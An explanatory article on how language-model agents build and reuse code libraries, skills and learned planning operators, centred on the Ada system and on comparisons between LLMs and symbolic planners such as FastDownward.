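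Almost all of this gain is in simplicity. Programs passed 86.6% of their tests with Opus 5.5's libraries and 86.4% with no library. The benchmark includes only problems solvable without a library, so it may understate how much a library can help with correctness. The weaker models also left much of the libraries unused. Orlanski and colleagues examined code that these models had written instead of calling a library function, and found that 41% of the lines duplicated something the library contained but had hidden or broken.

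### Do learned libraries help current models?

They help, mainly on tasks that a model can solve sometimes but not reliably. The most direct evidence is from robotics. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five language models write control code for 330 simulated robot tasks. The models either started every task from nothing or kept a library of code and notes from earlier tasks, with the same time per task in both conditions.

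The average gain from the library depended on how well the model did without one:

| Success rate without a library | Gain from the library |
| --- | --- |
| Below 30% | 3.0 points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points |
| Above 80% | 0.9 points |

Strong models had little left to gain, and weak ones rarely reused what they had saved, but for models in between, a single good function could turn failure into success. When Kimi K3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl, its program failed all ten tests because the gripper's fingers landed on top of the banana. An earlier banana task had produced a function that finds the fruit's long axis and pinches across it, and with that function the program passed all ten. If this pattern holds, libraries will help better models less on today's tasks but will start to help them on harder ones.

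The library's contents also matter. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved recipes for locating particular objects, and it kept adjusting old settings after they had failed in a new scene.

Libraries can also preserve mistakes. In one run where Opus 5 had to judge its own success, it wrote a faulty check and recorded it as reliable. The check then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Wang and colleagues point out that the process doesn't require an agent to retest a saved lesson. LILO is partly protected because it rebuilds its library each round from programs it has run against the examples.

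Many coding agents now use "skills", which are written instructions, sometimes packaged with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They resemble LILO's documented functions but contain much more prose. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that skills written by people with relevant expertise raised the average success rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence.

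That is not quite a test of library learning, since the agents had no solved tasks to learn from. Results are better when agents have them. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) reports that ten skills distilled from past coding tasks improved results on two other benchmarks with three models. In *SkillCommit* (2026), which tests new versions of a skill before accepting them, skills written by two larger models raised the accuracy of a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, by averages of 26 and 21 points across four tasks.

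Downloaded skills are much less useful. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench* and found no significant effect for 92 of them. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. The most useful skill, which added 17.7 points, led agents to use a configuration library that the task expected and that they otherwise often ignored. The most harmful one lowered the result by 17.0 points, and its templates sometimes overrode explicit instructions about where files should go.

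It is also hard to predict which skills will help, because that depends on the model and the software around it. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and software. On 37% of the tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

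## How does Ada learn the actions that a planner needs?

Like LILO, Ada (Action Domain Acquisition) builds a library, but it stores descriptions of actions instead of functions. In *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes the actions, and Ada keeps the ones that work in a simulated world.

### Planning with operators

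A planner takes a list of facts about the current situation, a goal, and a set of operators. It searches for a sequence of operators that makes the goal true, where each operator's conditions hold when it is applied. Researchers usually write these inputs in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ada passes its PDDL to an existing planner, FastDownward.

One of the operators Ada learned describes heating something in a microwave:

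- Before: the agent and a microwave are in the same place, and the agent is holding the object.
- After: the object is hot.

Suppose a cold egg is on the table and the goal is to have it there hot. With further operators for moving, picking up and putting down, the planner can find a plan in which the agent picks up the egg, goes to the microwave, heats the egg, returns and puts it down. If the heating operator left out the condition about holding the object, the planner might send the agent to the microwave without the egg. That plan would satisfy the operators' conditions but fail in the kitchen. The planner cannot detect the omission, just as LINC's prover cannot detect omissions in its formulas.

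Choosing the operators is the hard part. In Mini Minecraft, one of Ada's two test environments, the agent has more than 2,000 possible actions at each step and the longest task takes 26 steps, which allows more than 10^85 sequences. Larger actions such as "craft a sword" make the search much shorter, but only if the agent can carry them out. They also need to be useful in many tasks. People have usually written such operators by hand for each new domain.

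### From "bring a hot egg to the table" to a tested action

Ada handles the egg task in five steps:

1. The language model sketches a series of actions. Its prompt contains the task, the objects in the kitchen with their properties, and a few worked examples from other tasks. The sketch may include actions that do not exist yet, in this case heat-object.
2. The model writes a PDDL operator for each undefined action, using a fixed list of predicates such as "is hot". GPT-3.5 often made up predicates, so ordinary software deletes any that are not on the list and discards operators that have no effects left.
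3. The model translates the task into a formal goal. It offers several versions, because "the table" could mean a side table, a dining table or a desk.
4. FastDownward looks for a plan for each version.
5. A low-level search carries out the plan. It treats each operator's effect ("the egg is hot") as a small goal and tries sequences of basic actions, such as opening and switching on appliances, until one achieves it. It starts with sequences that have achieved the same kind of effect before.

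Wong and colleagues found that using the sketch from the first step as the plan was less accurate and less efficient than using the planner. Ada goes through all the tasks twice, and on the second pass its prompts include solved tasks and working operators from the first pass.

### Which actions stay in the library?

Ada counts how often each operator appears in a plan (*b*) and how often the low-level search then achieves its effect (*s*). It keeps an operator if *b* and the success rate *s*/*b* are both above set minimums. Here is how this would work with invented counts, if *b* had to be above 5 and *s*/*b* above 0.5:

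| Proposed operator | *b* | *s* | *s*/*b* | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat an object in a microwave | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Clean an object with a towel | 12 | 0 | 0.00 | No |
| Heat an object in a toaster | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | No, too few trials |

The language model proposed an operator for cleaning objects with just a towel, which is reasonable in most kitchens. Ada rejected it because the simulator counts an object as clean only after the agent has washed it in a sink.

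An operator gets credit for achieving its own effect even if the model mistranslated the task's goal, so such mistakes do not distort the counts. The rule is less effective at catching unnecessary conditions, because an operator that has them still works whenever the planner uses it. For example, the published Mini Minecraft library has two operators for harvesting beetroot, and one requires the agent to hold a tool that the other does not require.

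The whole procedure is automatic, although MIT News reported that a human operator scores and filters the proposals. The error may come from reading the planning term "operator" as meaning a person.

### The 2023 tests

Mini Minecraft has three sets of tasks. In the first, the agent mines a resource with the right tool, and in the second, it crafts an object. In the third, the compositional set, it starts with raw resources and two tools and has to make everything else it needs, using only operators learned on the first two sets. The other environment, ALFRED, is a simulated household with tasks such as putting a hot slice of potato on the counter. Its goals come from human annotators, and its solutions average about 50 basic actions.

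The researchers compared Ada with three simpler systems, each modelled on earlier work:

- Goal only, after LLM+P: the language model translates the goal, and low-level search tries to reach it directly. (The original LLM+P has operators written by people, so this version is weaker.)
- Subgoals, after SayCan: the model also lists the intermediate goals in order.
- Code, after Voyager: the model writes a library of Python skills and decides in what order to call them.

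All of them used GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| System | Mining | Crafting | Compositional | ALFRED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal only | 31 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Subgoals | 33 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Code | 15 | 39 | 10 | 2 |
| Ada | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |

(The paper also lists standard deviations of 7.5 and 4.1 points for Ada on the crafting and compositional sets. Those can't be right if the averages are 100%, so there is a misprint somewhere.)

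The subgoal and code systems both relied on GPT-3.5 to put the steps in order, and it was bad at this. In ALFRED it lost track of whether objects were inside appliances and whether the agent's only gripper was already full. The code system also collected hundreds of functions, which made the right one harder to pick. Ada's ALFRED library closely matched the eight operators that the benchmark's designers had written by hand. The one exception was slicing, which works with either of two knives, and Ada sometimes learned only one of them.

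With GPT-4, Ada solved 70% of the ALFRED household tasks, and the code system solved 11%. On the compositional Minecraft set, Ada solved 100% and the code system 11%. MIT News reported these differences as improvements in accuracy of "59 and 89 percent", but they are percentage points. Ada solved about six times as many household tasks as the code system and nine times as many Minecraft tasks. Ada's ALFRED score was 9 points lower with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, the weaker model.

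### What Ada was given

The researchers gave Ada the predicates, operators for picking up and placing things, an action that moved the agent straight to a chosen location, and software that turned each scene into a list of facts. They also supplied correct formal goals for a tenth of the tasks as examples for the language model.

The scoring was also generous, because a task counted as solved if any of the proposed goals led to success. The correct goal was among the top four 92% of the time, but a real household robot would have to choose one interpretation. Ada was tested on the same 223 ALFRED tasks it had learned from, and the researchers had removed 27 others whose instructions left out the object or skill.

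The compositional Minecraft result is better evidence that the operators carry over to new tasks. But Mini Minecraft's goals are in simple, computer-generated English, and GPT-3.5's training data probably included a lot of text about the real game.

The comparison with Voyager is the least informative because the researchers tested their own reimplementation of it in environments the original was not built for. I think the scores are good evidence that GPT-3.5 planned badly and that Ada's operators were useful, but they don't measure how far Ada was ahead of the best rival systems.

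### Learning predicates as well

Later systems need less of this help. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which Tenenbaum coauthored, invents its own predicates. Each is a short Python program that can query a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) about a picture of the scene. The predicate "is holding", for example, first checks the robot's fingers. If they are open, it returns false. Otherwise it queries the vision-language model about whether the robot is holding the block.

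To find useful predicates, the system shows the model situations in which a skill worked and others in which it failed, and asks it to write code that tells them apart. The system then picks a small set of predicates that predicts success well. In five simulated robot domains, it solved nearly all the test tasks, which had more objects than the training tasks, and did about as well as hand-designed predicates. In one domain, a button turns on a machine only if both sides of a balance hold the same number of blocks. The robot had to discover this rule by trying things out, because general knowledge would not reveal it.

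Ordinary operators also describe only the changes that an agent's actions cause. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which Tenenbaum also co-authored, adds processes that run by themselves, such as water heating up or dominoes falling. Each process has a condition, an effect and a probable delay. The language model suggests several versions of a process, and Bayesian scoring selects the one that best explains the robot's observations, favoring simple descriptions.

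*ExoPredicator* solved nearly all tasks in three domains and over 80% in the other two. In the water-boiling domain, it learned that water spills if there is no jug under the tap, but did not learn that it also spills if the jug is full. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which planned directly and had a demonstration to copy, did well at making coffee but much worse where it had to discover a rule or combine skills in new ways. Both systems depend on ready-made motor skills, and *ExoPredicator* also starts with basic predicates and one or two demonstrations.

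Other groups are working on the same problem. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) also learns visual predicates and PDDL-style operators. In *PDDL-ART* (2026), vision-language models write the PDDL after seeing a demonstration. When GPT-5.5 wrote it in a single attempt, the resulting plan matched the demonstration 55% of the time, compared with 93.3% when automatic checks and corrections were added. Even a much newer model than Ada's therefore benefits from having its operators tested.

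### Do language models still need a planner?

Language models need a symbolic planner much less than they did in 2023. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems in PDDL, some with hundreds of objects, and checked every plan with a validation program. They also tested a version with all the names replaced by random strings, so that the models could not rely on the meanings of words like "truck".

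| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner tested | 234 | 234 |

GPT-3.5, the model in Ada's main experiments, did not solve any problems. This helps explain why the systems that relied on it for planning did so badly, and those results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

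In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains. Fast Downward, the planner Ada uses, solved 27.1% and 14.6% within five minutes. The researchers deliberately chose problems that are hard for planners, so the gap is not typical, but it shows that exact search can solve fewer problems than a language model.

Planners still need far less computation than language models, often solving a problem in seconds on one processor core, and some can guarantee the shortest plan. They also still do better on some problems, such as coordinating planetary rovers, where the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

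Smaller models still have trouble planning alone. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about single actions, such as whether an action is possible now, but hardly helped with questions about what can ever be reached from a given situation, which a planner answers by systematic search. In *EvoPlan* (2026), direct planning by a language model fell to 0% when the names were misleading or meaningless, while a hybrid built on the open model Qwen3-32B still solved 74.0% and 78.7%. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), which used the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to read the scenes, symbolic search also did far better than direct planning.

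In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a design close to Ada's on household tasks. A language model writes the goal and a set of Python functions that say when each action is possible and what it changes, and a search program finds the plan. This design solved 71.4% of tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.8% for the best method that prompted a language model to plan without further training. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the two approaches performed about equally (74.7% and 75.0%). Search seems to help most when the difficulty lies in the details of the scene.

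The strongest models can now skip the symbolic layer and control a robot directly. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Astra choose a robot's movements from camera images. It succeeded on 83.3% of a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system. When the model first wrote out its own plan, it succeeded in 37 of 60 trials, compared with 39 without the plan, but this experiment does not test a symbolic planner. The model also used exact tools unprompted, usually writing code to calculate joint angles when asked for them.

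*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best published results on most of twelve benchmarks, but had its lowest success rates on long household activities and long navigation tasks. It lost track of what it had finished and of side effects, such as a refrigerator left open. A planner's list of facts would record the open door, as long as the operator for opening it included that effect.

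The planning problems in *SafeGen-LLM* and in the study by Corrêa and colleagues came with correct operators, so they test only planning, the half of the work that Ada leaves to FastDownward. Finding out which actions are possible in a new environment and what they do is a separate problem, and a model that plans well can still be wrong about the towel. Learned operators would be useful even if a language model did all the planning, because a validation program needs them to check a plan before a robot carries it out.
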